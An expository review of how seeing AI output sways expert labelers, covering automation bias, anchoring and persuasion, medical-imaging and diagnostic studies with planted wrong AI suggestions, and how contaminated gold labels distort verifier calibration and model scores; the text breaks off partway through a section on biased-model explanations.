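# How AI outputs sway experts who label data, and what that does to gold labels

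## How expert labels are made and where AI output enters

A gold label is a label that evaluators treat as the truth when they score an AI model. For example, a doctor's diagnosis based on a patient's record becomes a gold label when someone compares a model's diagnosis with it. Evaluators ask experts for these labels when no answer key exists. Some of these experts now see a language model's output while they work. Their labels then tend to move toward that output, even where it is wrong, although evaluators rely on the labels to find such errors.

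Labeling usually starts with written guidelines. One or more people judge each item, and a rule turns their judgments into a single label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave each excerpt from a set of community conversations to five annotators and kept a label if at least three had chosen it. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset on what short texts reveal about their speakers, used one trained annotator per language and a senior expert who settled selected disputes.

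### Gold labels and verifier calibration

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often leave most of the grading to a verifier, an automated checker (usually another language model) that accepts or rejects a model's answer. Experts label only a small set to show how often the verifier errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which requires the verifier's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). In the paper's running example, these are 90% and 70%.

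Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and half are right. A verifier accepts 450 of the 500 right answers and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so the raw score is 60%. An evaluator who knows the two acceptance rates, 90% and 30%, can recover the true score of 50%. Calibrating the verifier means estimating those rates from items that have both a verdict and a gold label.

The labeled set can be very small. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labeled items are enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) reports human checks of 57 decisions by one model judge and 30 by another, with 70% agreement on the 30. Changing one of those 30 labels would move the agreement figure by more than three points. Evaluators may also reuse a labeled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes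 calibration sets specific to one model under test from sets specific to the verifier, which can be reused for new models as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same. A wrong gold label in a reusable set affects the score of every model the verifier grades afterwards.

Experts make labeling mistakes even without AI influence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that when evaluators take fallible human labels at face value, calibration measures how well the verifier agrees with the annotator, not with the truth. Evaluators can use known human error rates to correct for this, but only if human and verifier errors are independent given the truth. For instance, the verifier must be no more likely to accept a wrong answer that the expert accepted than one the expert rejected.

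The 500 wrong answers above show why. The verifier accepts 150 of them. Suppose the expert accepts 50 and recognizes every right answer. If her 50 mistakes fall at random, about 15 of them are among the verifier's 150. The 450 answers she marks as wrong then include 135 that the verifier accepted, so its measured rate of false acceptance (judging a wrong answer to be correct) stays at 30%. If she instead saw the verdicts and all 50 mistakes came from going along with them, her 450 would include only 100 verifier errors, and the measured rate would drop to 22%, even though she made the same number of mistakes. Her errors may not be independent of the verifier's even if she never sees its verdicts, since a misleading item may fool both, but evaluators can prevent the dependence that comes from showing her the verdicts.

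### Four points of exposure

The earliest point where AI output can enter is pre-annotation, in which a model labels the item and the expert then accepts, edits or rejects the label. Accepting it takes almost no effort. In one condition of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the annotation screen highlighted GPT-4's choices among the options before the annotator had made any.

When a model suggests a label with a rationale, the expert still enters her own label, but she sees the model's proposal and reasons beside the item. Unlike a highlighted option alone, the reasons direct her to some of the evidence and offer an interpretation of it. Schroeder and colleagues tested suggestions without reasons, shown as a line of proposed tags under the text. Annotators still adopted the suggestions heavily, and the model's measured performance rose when the resulting labels served as the truth, which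 is score inflation. The annotators were crowdworkers labeling subjective material, so the experiment is better evidence of how scores become inflated than of how far suggestions would sway an expert.

Often the item is itself a model's answer, and the expert marks it right or wrong. Lee and colleagues assume this arrangement for their calibration set. The expert has to see the answer to judge it, but an evaluator can still withhold the model's explanation, stated confidence and name, as well as the verifier's verdict. An expert who is persuaded by a wrong answer will mark it right, and this false acceptance is the error that the label should catch.

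Model output can also enter after people have labeled blind, meaning without seeing any model output about the item's label. When two labels conflict, the adjudicator who resolves them may also see the model's label. Gao and colleagues had their annotators judge independently before anyone considered model output, citing the risk of anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which the model and the annotator disagreed. Because each label was a yes or a no, an adjudicator who knew the annotator's label and that the model disagreed would also know the model's label.

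Reviewing only the cases where the annotator and the model disagree can raise agreement with the model but never lower it, even if the adjudicator is immune to influence. This is because a reopened case either keeps the annotator's label or takes the model's. Items that both labeled wrong in the same way are not reopened. Gao and colleagues limited the drift by keeping the annotator's label unless clear evidence warranted a change, and they also ran random audits.

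### Automation bias, anchoring and persuasion

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a patient with chest pain. An AI system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B, and 11% spread over a range of other conditions. The patient has one of those others, condition E, and the treatment for A is dangerous for people with E. A could be a heart attack and E a tear in the wall of the aorta. A cardiologist labeling the record for a test set, with the system's output in view, might write "heart attack" even if the record contains a sign of the tear, a difference in blood pressure between the two arms. She could reach that label in several ways.

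One is automation bias, in which the cardiologist follows the automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence herself. Holm and colleagues quote a definition that calls it a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on her research for NASA with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary information. The cardiologist makes one if she copies "heart attack" from the screen without comparing the two pressure readings. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. She makes one if the system highlights abnormal findings but not the pressure difference, and she looks only at the highlights.

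Skitka's evidence came from a simple flight simulator. Eighty undergraduates monitored gauges and a map, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23% followed all six.

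Students in a simulator may not behave like cardiologists, but a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can still reduce it. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, those who had learned about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students to verify every directive made no reliable difference.

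Anchoring affects even people who do check. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described how people estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually by too little. In its best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. The number plainly carried no information about the answer, so anchoring, unlike following an adviser, does not depend on trusting the source.

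An anchored cardiologist reads the whole record, notices the pressure difference, and lowers the probability of a heart attack from 76% to perhaps 55%. Heart attack is still her leading diagnosis, so she writes it down, though she might have put it at 30% if she had started from a blank page. The classic demonstration of anchoring used numbers, while most gold labels are categories. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found anchoring in categorical decisions too, but they tested language models acting as judges, not people.

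Persuasion requires an argument, such as a paragraph in the system's output explaining that the heart tracing fits a heart attack and that an old narrowing in one arm accounts for the pressure difference. Suppose the cardiologist weighs that paragraph against the record and agrees with it. The explanation is wrong, and it has changed her mind even though she skipped no check and did not anchor on a number. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that explanations computed after a prediction can raise a clinician's trust without improving her ability to tell correct output from incorrect. He grades the evidence for this as a weak signal from a single critique.

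The gold set records "heart attack" whatever led the expert to choose it, so the label doesn't show the cause. Experimenters separate the causes by changing what the screen shows. If labels change when the screen shows only the AI's answer, persuasion cannot be the reason. If labels change further when experimenters add an explanation, that points to persuasion.

### When following advice is reasonable

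Experts who over-rely on AI advice are not always careless. The doctor in Holm and colleagues' case is a junior in a busy emergency department, and she believes, on good grounds, that the system diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. Overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague. Holm and colleagues argue that doctors in her position are usually not negligent when they over-rely on such advice. Physicians also defer to human experts. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the experimenters attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Good advice also helps patients. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

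Simple arithmetic further strengthens the case for deference. If a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert working alone answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on an average of 26 questions out of 100. The model will be right on 18 of those and the expert on 8. An expert who only wants correct answers should therefore defer to the model when they disagree, because it will be right about 69% of the time.

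If she always defers to the model, her labels improve from 80% to 90% correct, but they become useless for checking the model, which would score 100% against them whatever its real accuracy. Her unaided labels contain twice as many mistakes and agree with the model on only 74% of the questions. Yet an evaluator who knows that she is right 80% of the time can work back from that 74% to the model's true accuracy of 90%. Although a patient wants the most accurate diagnosis available, whatever its source, an evaluator needs labels whose errors are separate from the model's and will accept some loss of accuracy to get them.

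### The basic comparison

Agreement between an expert and a model doesn't show that the model influenced the expert, since both may be right. To measure influence, researchers have people label the same items with and without the AI output, and split the results by whether the output was right. They need the split because following correct output fixes human mistakes while following wrong output copies the model's mistakes into the labels, and these effects partly cancel in the overall accuracy.

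In Skitka's flight experiment, participants who had the aid were more accurate overall but missed more events when it gave no prompt. On the 88 events where the aid prompted correctly, they averaged 83.03 correct responses, against 71.85 for participants without it. On the six events where it gave no prompt, they missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68, so a report of overall accuracy would not have shown the additional misses.

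Her two groups consisted of different people. A stronger design has the same people label in both conditions, with a gap between sessions so that they forget the items. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of this type. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

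The split requires a truth that comes from neither the labeler nor the model, such as a biopsy result. It also requires enough wrong output to measure its effect, which is why many experimenters use planted errors, wrong AI suggestions inserted to see whether people follow them. Planted errors give a clean estimate of what happens when the output is wrong, but their frequency in an experiment is a poor guide to how often labelers see wrong output at work.

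When experts grade a model's answer, researchers can't include a control condition without that answer. They can instead vary what accompanies it, for instance by showing the explanation to only half of the graders. They can also have experts work out their own answer before seeing the model's, or plant wrong answers among right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the experts accept.

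## Medical image readers shown planted wrong suggestions

Radiologists and pathologists spend much of their day sorting images into categories, such as a level of suspicion or a type of tumor. Developers of medical AI use the same categories as gold labels. A biopsy or a second kind of scan can often show which category is correct, so researchers can plant wrong suggestions to test readers (the doctors who interpret the images).

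### How far wrong suggestions move readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that rises with the suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

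With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

These figures compare different mammograms, not the same ones with and without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, readers would have done worse on them anyway. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the 12 correctly unaided, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists, but the study doesn't show how much of it difficulty does explain.

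A low score also doesn't prove that a reader copied the suggestion, since she can reject it and still choose a wrong category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, used a stricter count, recording automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong category or management plan. But the resident might have made the same mistake alone, so this count also needs an unaided comparison.

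Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists with one to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed a biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. For each image, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

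The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. One of the researchers had chosen all the results, which were the same in each session, but the radiologists thought they were trying a different AI program each time. Of the 90 results, 78 were correct and 12 were planted errors, with eight normal images marked abnormal and four cancers marked normal. The researchers later excluded one radiologist who had suspected the experiment was about the readers' own behavior, so the findings come from five radiologists.

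Without AI, the radiologists missed the four cancers in 2.7% of readings. When the AI result was "Normal", they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on the session. On the eight normal images, they recommended an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time when the AI result was "Abnormal".

The missed cancers are the clearer result, because the same radiologists had almost always read those images correctly. But five radiologists and four cancers make only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The session without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones. However, the radiologists became more accurate on images with correct AI results and less accurate on those with wrong results, which a simple order effect would not produce.

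Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a real model makes. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) gave 11 pathologists a working model and studied the model's own errors. The pathologists distinguished two liver cancers on 80 tissue slides, a distinction that can decide whether a patient may receive a transplant. Each pathologist read every slide twice, once with the model and once without, at least two weeks apart. In assisted readings, the pathologist uploaded part of the tumor image and saw a probability for each cancer, with a heatmap of the regions that contributed to it. The model was right 84.2% of the time.

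When the model's prediction was wrong, the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis fell to about a quarter of their odds without the model, and when it was right, their odds rose by a factor of 4.3. A pathologist who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 50% of the time with a wrong prediction and 94% with a right one.

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy most on the hardest slides. These showed poorly differentiated tumors, whose cells have lost most of the features of the tissue they came from. The pathologists' accuracy on these slides was 0.76 unaided, 0.947 with a correct prediction and 0.310 with a wrong one. On the easier slides, the three figures were 0.917, 0.982 and 0.654. The drop from 0.76 to 0.310 probably overstates the model's influence, because 0.76 covers all the hard slides, while 0.310 covers only those the model got wrong, which may have been difficult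 for people too. The odds don't have this problem because they compare readings of the same slides.

Researchers can also ask for an unaided judgment just before they show the AI output. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this online with 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and sometimes report on them. Each participant said whether each of three examinations, from a set of 21, showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, followed by the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

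Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% where the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% where it was wrong, but only the rise was statistically significant. The loss may have been small because participants had already committed to an answer, or because the AI was visibly poor. Viewing conditions were also far from clinical, with 43% of participants using a phone and 3% a diagnostic display. Unaided accuracy on this yes-or-no task was 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these results are better evidence of people's willingness to switch answers than of how professionals read images.

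### Recorded disagreement and marked regions

The three AI sessions in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment differed in what the radiologists were told and shown. In one, the experimenter said that the AI result would be deleted, and in another that it would be kept. The rate of unnecessary follow-up on the eight normal images was 80.5% in the "delete" session and 86.0% in the "keep" session, a small but statistically significant difference. The radiologists also missed more of the four cancers in the "keep" session, 33.0% against 26.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

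Bernstein and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with an AI feels riskier when the disagreement is recorded. No patient or court would ever see the records from their experiment, so the pressure in a hospital could be greater. An annotation tool that stores the model's label next to the expert's creates a similar record, although the experiment did not test such a tool.

This complicates a common proposal for reducing automation bias, which is to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. Dratsch told RSNA, in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, that this can help. The effect may depend on what users feel accountable for. Having to explain their reasons may make readers look more closely, but expecting to answer for overruling the AI gives them a motive to agree with it.

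In the last session, the AI results were again kept, and a box marked the suspicious region on every image with an "Abnormal" result. The radiologists missed 20.7% of the four cancers in this session, compared with 33.0% when results were kept without boxes. Unnecessary follow-up fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The boxes helped with the missed cancers, which is odd because the AI result for those images was "Normal" and they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice may also explain the improvement, since the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times. No session combined boxes with deleted results, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits of the two measures would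 add up.

### Better readings but less useful labels

AI assistance often improves readings overall, because the AI is usually right. The 11 liver pathologists' accuracy went from 0.898 to 0.914 with the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger studies of breast screening found clearer gains. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested an approved AI system on 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were better at telling which ones had cancer when they used it. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity was the same, and there was 44% less reading work.

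Some of this gain comes from a second look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising their ratings after seeing AI output. When they changed a category, some said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An expert may therefore report more confidence in a label without finding anything new in the image.

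In a study of throat biopsies, pathologists did better overall with AI help but also copied some of the model's errors. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 slides with and without a model, at least two weeks apart. The slides ranged from healthy tissue through two grades of precancerous change to invasive cancer. The screen showed the model's diagnosis, a heatmap and a confidence score marked as high or low.

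The eight pathologists made 312 assisted readings of slides with invasive cancer and missed the cancer in 35 of them. At their unaided sensitivity of 0.827, they would have missed it in about 54, so the model prevented more misses than it caused. But the model had also missed the cancer in 19 of the 35, all from six slides on which its confidence was marked as low.

The pathologist had recognized the cancer without the model in only five of those 19 readings, on four of the slides. The other 14 may have been difficult for both the pathologist and the model. Without the unaided readings, an evaluator would have counted all 19 as copied errors, nearly four times as many as the comparison supports.

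The pathologists' average agreement with each other also rose when they used the model, from 0.616 to 0.736 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators often treat agreement between annotators as evidence that labels are good. Some of the increase was real improvement, since agreement with the expert reference rose too. But people who see the same model output can also agree because they repeat its mistakes, and kappa doesn't distinguish that from agreement on correct labels.

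When an expert makes the same mistake as the model, an evaluator who relies on the expert's label can't detect the model's error. The liver cancer experiment allowed only two diagnoses, so any pathologist who was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction had given the same diagnosis as the model. On the hardest slides, this happened in 69% of readings with a wrong prediction. If those readings became gold labels, 69% of the model's errors in them would be scored as correct, even though the pathologists' overall accuracy had not fallen.

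### Test conditions and labeling work

Bernstein et al. and Kiani et al. each compared the same readers on the same images, so their results are strong evidence that wrong AI output changes the category an expert enters. The size of the effect in an actual labeling project is much less certain.

One reason is how often the AI was wrong. It erred on 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, 43% of the radiography examinations and 13% of the chest X-rays. Sánchez points out that the mammography figure is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Errors this frequent can change how readers behave. In the radiography study, participants' average trust in AI, rated from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 in both groups after three examinations.

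Adding extra cases of disease to a test set, as most of these researchers did, also changes the mix of errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, consider software that detects 91.2% of brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy scans. About 2% of people have an aneurysm, so in ordinary use the software would raise a false alarm on around 16% of all scans and miss an aneurysm in fewer than one scan in 500. In a test set where half of the scans contain an aneurysm, it would miss one in about one scan in 23, so labelers would see far more of the AI's misses than doctors do in routine work.

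The experiments were also short. Readers saw the AI output for a few dozen images and had no chance to learn over months where it fails. Longer use could make them more skeptical or more trusting. Paola Clauser warns, in an editorial quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that radiologists used to good performance may overlook a change in the AI after a software update.

Finally, the readers were making diagnoses or follow-up decisions, not reference labels. A radiologist who knows that her answers will be used to test the AI might check its suggestions more carefully. Bernstein and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this situation. The radiologists believed they were helping to evaluate a series of AI programs and still followed the wrong results, but nobody had told them that their answers would serve as the reference labels.

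### Whether experience protects a reader

Evaluators could protect their labels by hiring senior readers if those readers resisted wrong suggestions, but the studies appear to disagree on whether they do. Very experienced radiologists did much worse when shown wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, but wrong suggestions hardly affected the most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment.

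Kim and colleagues had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without commercial detection software, at least four weeks apart. The readers were three residents with up to a year in neuroradiology, three certified radiologists and three certified neuroradiologists. The researchers chose ten scans on which the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Readers rated each artery segment on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

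Each group gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked segments. The residents gave 19 "certainly not present" ratings without the software and seven with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, up from nine. The certified radiologists went from 18 "certainly not present" ratings to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

The number of readers is one possible reason for the different results. With three neuroradiologists and 30 pairs of ratings, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. The mammography experiment had 324 readings, from 27 radiologists who each saw 12 wrong suggestions. But the neuroradiologists' count did not change at all, and the same number of ratings was enough to detect the residents' shift. The small sample might have hidden a weak effect on the neuroradiologists, but probably not one as strong as the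 effect on the residents.

How the researchers built trust explains little of the difference in results, since both experiments opened with correct AI output, on ten mammograms in one and five brain scans in the other. The cases that followed did differ. Half of the later brain scans contained a false alarm, and a neuroradiologist who recognized the first few would have had good reason to discount the rest. Neither study tested this explanation.

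The comparisons also differ. Kim and colleagues measured changes on the same artery segments, whereas the 37-point gap for very experienced mammography readers may partly reflect differences in difficulty between mammograms, so the real effect on these readers could be smaller than 37 points.

The type of error does the most to reconcile the two studies. The aneurysm experiment tested only false alarms, while the mammography suggestions could be too high or too low. When the suggested category was too high, the nearest equivalent of a false alarm, Dratsch and colleagues found an average degree of bias of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers. In both studies, experience helped against AI output that overstated disease.

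False alarms are also relatively easy to check, because the software marks where to look. Half of the false alarms in the aneurysm study were loops in a blood vessel, and most of the others were places where a small artery branches off, both of which neuroradiologists see often. The eight normal chest X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment were evidently harder to judge, since radiologists recommended follow-up for about half of them even without AI. Those radiologists did follow the false alarms, and a box around the suspicious region made little difference.

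Seniority seems to help less when checking a suggestion takes as much skill as making the original diagnosis. The readers in Kiani and colleagues' study included three specialists in digestive and liver disease, with eight, eight and 35 years of practice. The harm from wrong predictions appeared at every level of experience. The readers had to choose between two cancers that can look alike under the microscope, and a heatmap could show them which parts of the image had influenced the model's prediction but not which cancer it was.

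Other evidence on experience is weaker. Rainey and colleagues found that students said they changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. Students also lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong, 9.6 points against 4.3, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Among the throat biopsies, two less experienced pathologists accepted predictions that badly understated a cancer, while one specialist accepted a milder understatement and another partly corrected the model, but these are only a few readings by four people. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in error between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms.

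AI misleads experienced readers most when it misses something. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study, *Automation bias in action*, had a median of 14 years' experience, yet they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI gave no warning. The reading with AI always came second, after a six-week gap, but having seen the cancers before is unlikely to have made readers worse at finding them. In her editorial, Clauser also says that experienced radiologists judge false alarms well but are misled by misses.

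An older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, as described by Bernstein and colleagues, found a similar effect. One group of readers used an earlier kind of detection software, and a different group worked without it. On cancers that the software had missed, 21% of readers with the software said that cancer was present, compared with 46% of readers without it.

A miss is harder to catch than a false alarm because nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the reader has to search the whole image as if the AI weren't there. Kim and colleagues did not test misses, but many of their readers said they trusted that the software's makers had tuned it to catch every aneurysm, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. The neuroradiologists who reliably rejected its false alarms might have done much worse on a scan where it missed an aneurysm.

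## Physicians given wrong AI diagnoses in written cases

Doctors also diagnose from written records. The AI output in these cases usually comes from a language model, which can give a diagnosis and a paragraph of supporting reasoning. Researchers test its influence on doctors with vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients whose diagnoses the researchers already know.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

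Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the most direct test, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from June to August 2025. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could use ordinary diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

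The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. The control group could read ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, copied in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls these errors "subtle yet clinically significant" and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order, so physicians couldn't guess from a case's position whether the advice was wrong.

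For each case, physicians listed three leading diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. The chosen diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer and 9 if it was reasonable, and every other item earned at most one point. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. Syfrah (2025), another copy of the registry entry, lists only the graders as blinded. Participants who guessed the trial's purpose would probably have trusted the advice less, which would make the measured effect too small.

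The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If so, and if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 28 points on the full score and 37 on the final diagnosis.

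The loss was probably even larger among physicians who read the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors couldn't have misled the rest. A labeler whose screen shows the model's answer beside each item can't easily avoid it. However, the physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have been the least sure of their own diagnoses, and the others might have resisted the errors better if they had seen them.

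### The missing group without AI

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with correct advice, not how much worse they did than with no advice. In cases where the other group saw wrong advice, the control physicians could read a correct recommendation, which may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone.

Suppose 75% of physicians would diagnose a case correctly unaided, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The trial would show a 30-point gap between correct and wrong advice, but only 15 of those points would be harm relative to blind labeling. If the AI were wrong in one case out of ten, the physicians' overall accuracy would still rise from 75% to 87% with its advice.

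Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did include physicians who worked without a language model. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% on average with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap that could be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%. If the control physicians in Lahore gained as little from correct advice, most of the 14-point difference was harm from the wrong advice. But the control physicians had a finished recommendation for each case, which may be easier to use than general access to a model.

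### From diagnostic scores to labels

A gold label is usually a single answer, while the main score in the Lahore trial also gave credit for reasoning. The researchers' first plan, registered in April as *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gave reasoning even more weight. In that plan, the final diagnosis could earn only two points, no more than a single supporting finding. The diagnosis was later worth 18 points, which brought the main score closer to measuring whether the physician chose the right disease.

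The separate score for the final diagnosis is closer still, but it allows half credit, so an 18-point drop could mean that many physicians moved from the best answer to a reasonable one, or that half as many moved to a wrong one. The spread of the scores suggests the second explanation. If every answer had earned either 0 or 100, averages of 76.1% and 90.5% would give standard deviations of about 43 and 29 points. The reported standard deviations are 42.5 and 28.9, so half credit must have been rare.

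If every physician finished all six cases, each group produced 132 final diagnoses. Used as labels, these would include about 32 mistakes from the group given flawed advice and about 12 from the control group. The scores don't show how many of the additional mistakes repeated the planted error, since a physician confused by the advice could also have chosen a third disease.

The result also depends on only three flawed cases, which may not represent the mistakes that language models usually make. More obvious errors might have misled far fewer physicians. The researchers had planned for 25 physicians per group, enough to detect an 8-point difference, so the sample was adequate for an effect of this size, but adding participants would not show how representative the three cases are.

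The cases were also fictitious. Whoever writes a vignette chooses which clues to include, but a real record may lack the one that would expose a wrong diagnosis, so errors could be harder to catch in real cases. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained an error, which may have put some physicians on their guard.

### What AI training can and can't do

The physicians had taken 20 hours of AI training, but wrong advice still influenced them. Training helped in Skitka's flight simulator, but this trial can't show whether it helped here because every participant had taken it.

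The content of the training may matter as well. Learning to write good prompts is little help to a physician who receives a finished recommendation. She may know that models make mistakes, but she needs medical knowledge to recognize which recommendations contain them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which used written breast-imaging cases, the odds of automation bias among more senior residents were less than a tenth of those among junior residents. Only 20 residents took part, so the true difference could be much smaller. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since turned to nudges at the moment of decision in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

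### Explanations from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is reasoning badly. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for each patient.

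Every clinician began with two vignettes without AI, which gave the researchers the unaided baseline that the Lahore trial lacks. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one, which repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rates women's risk of heart failure too low because it learned from data in which doctors had underdiagnosed them. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

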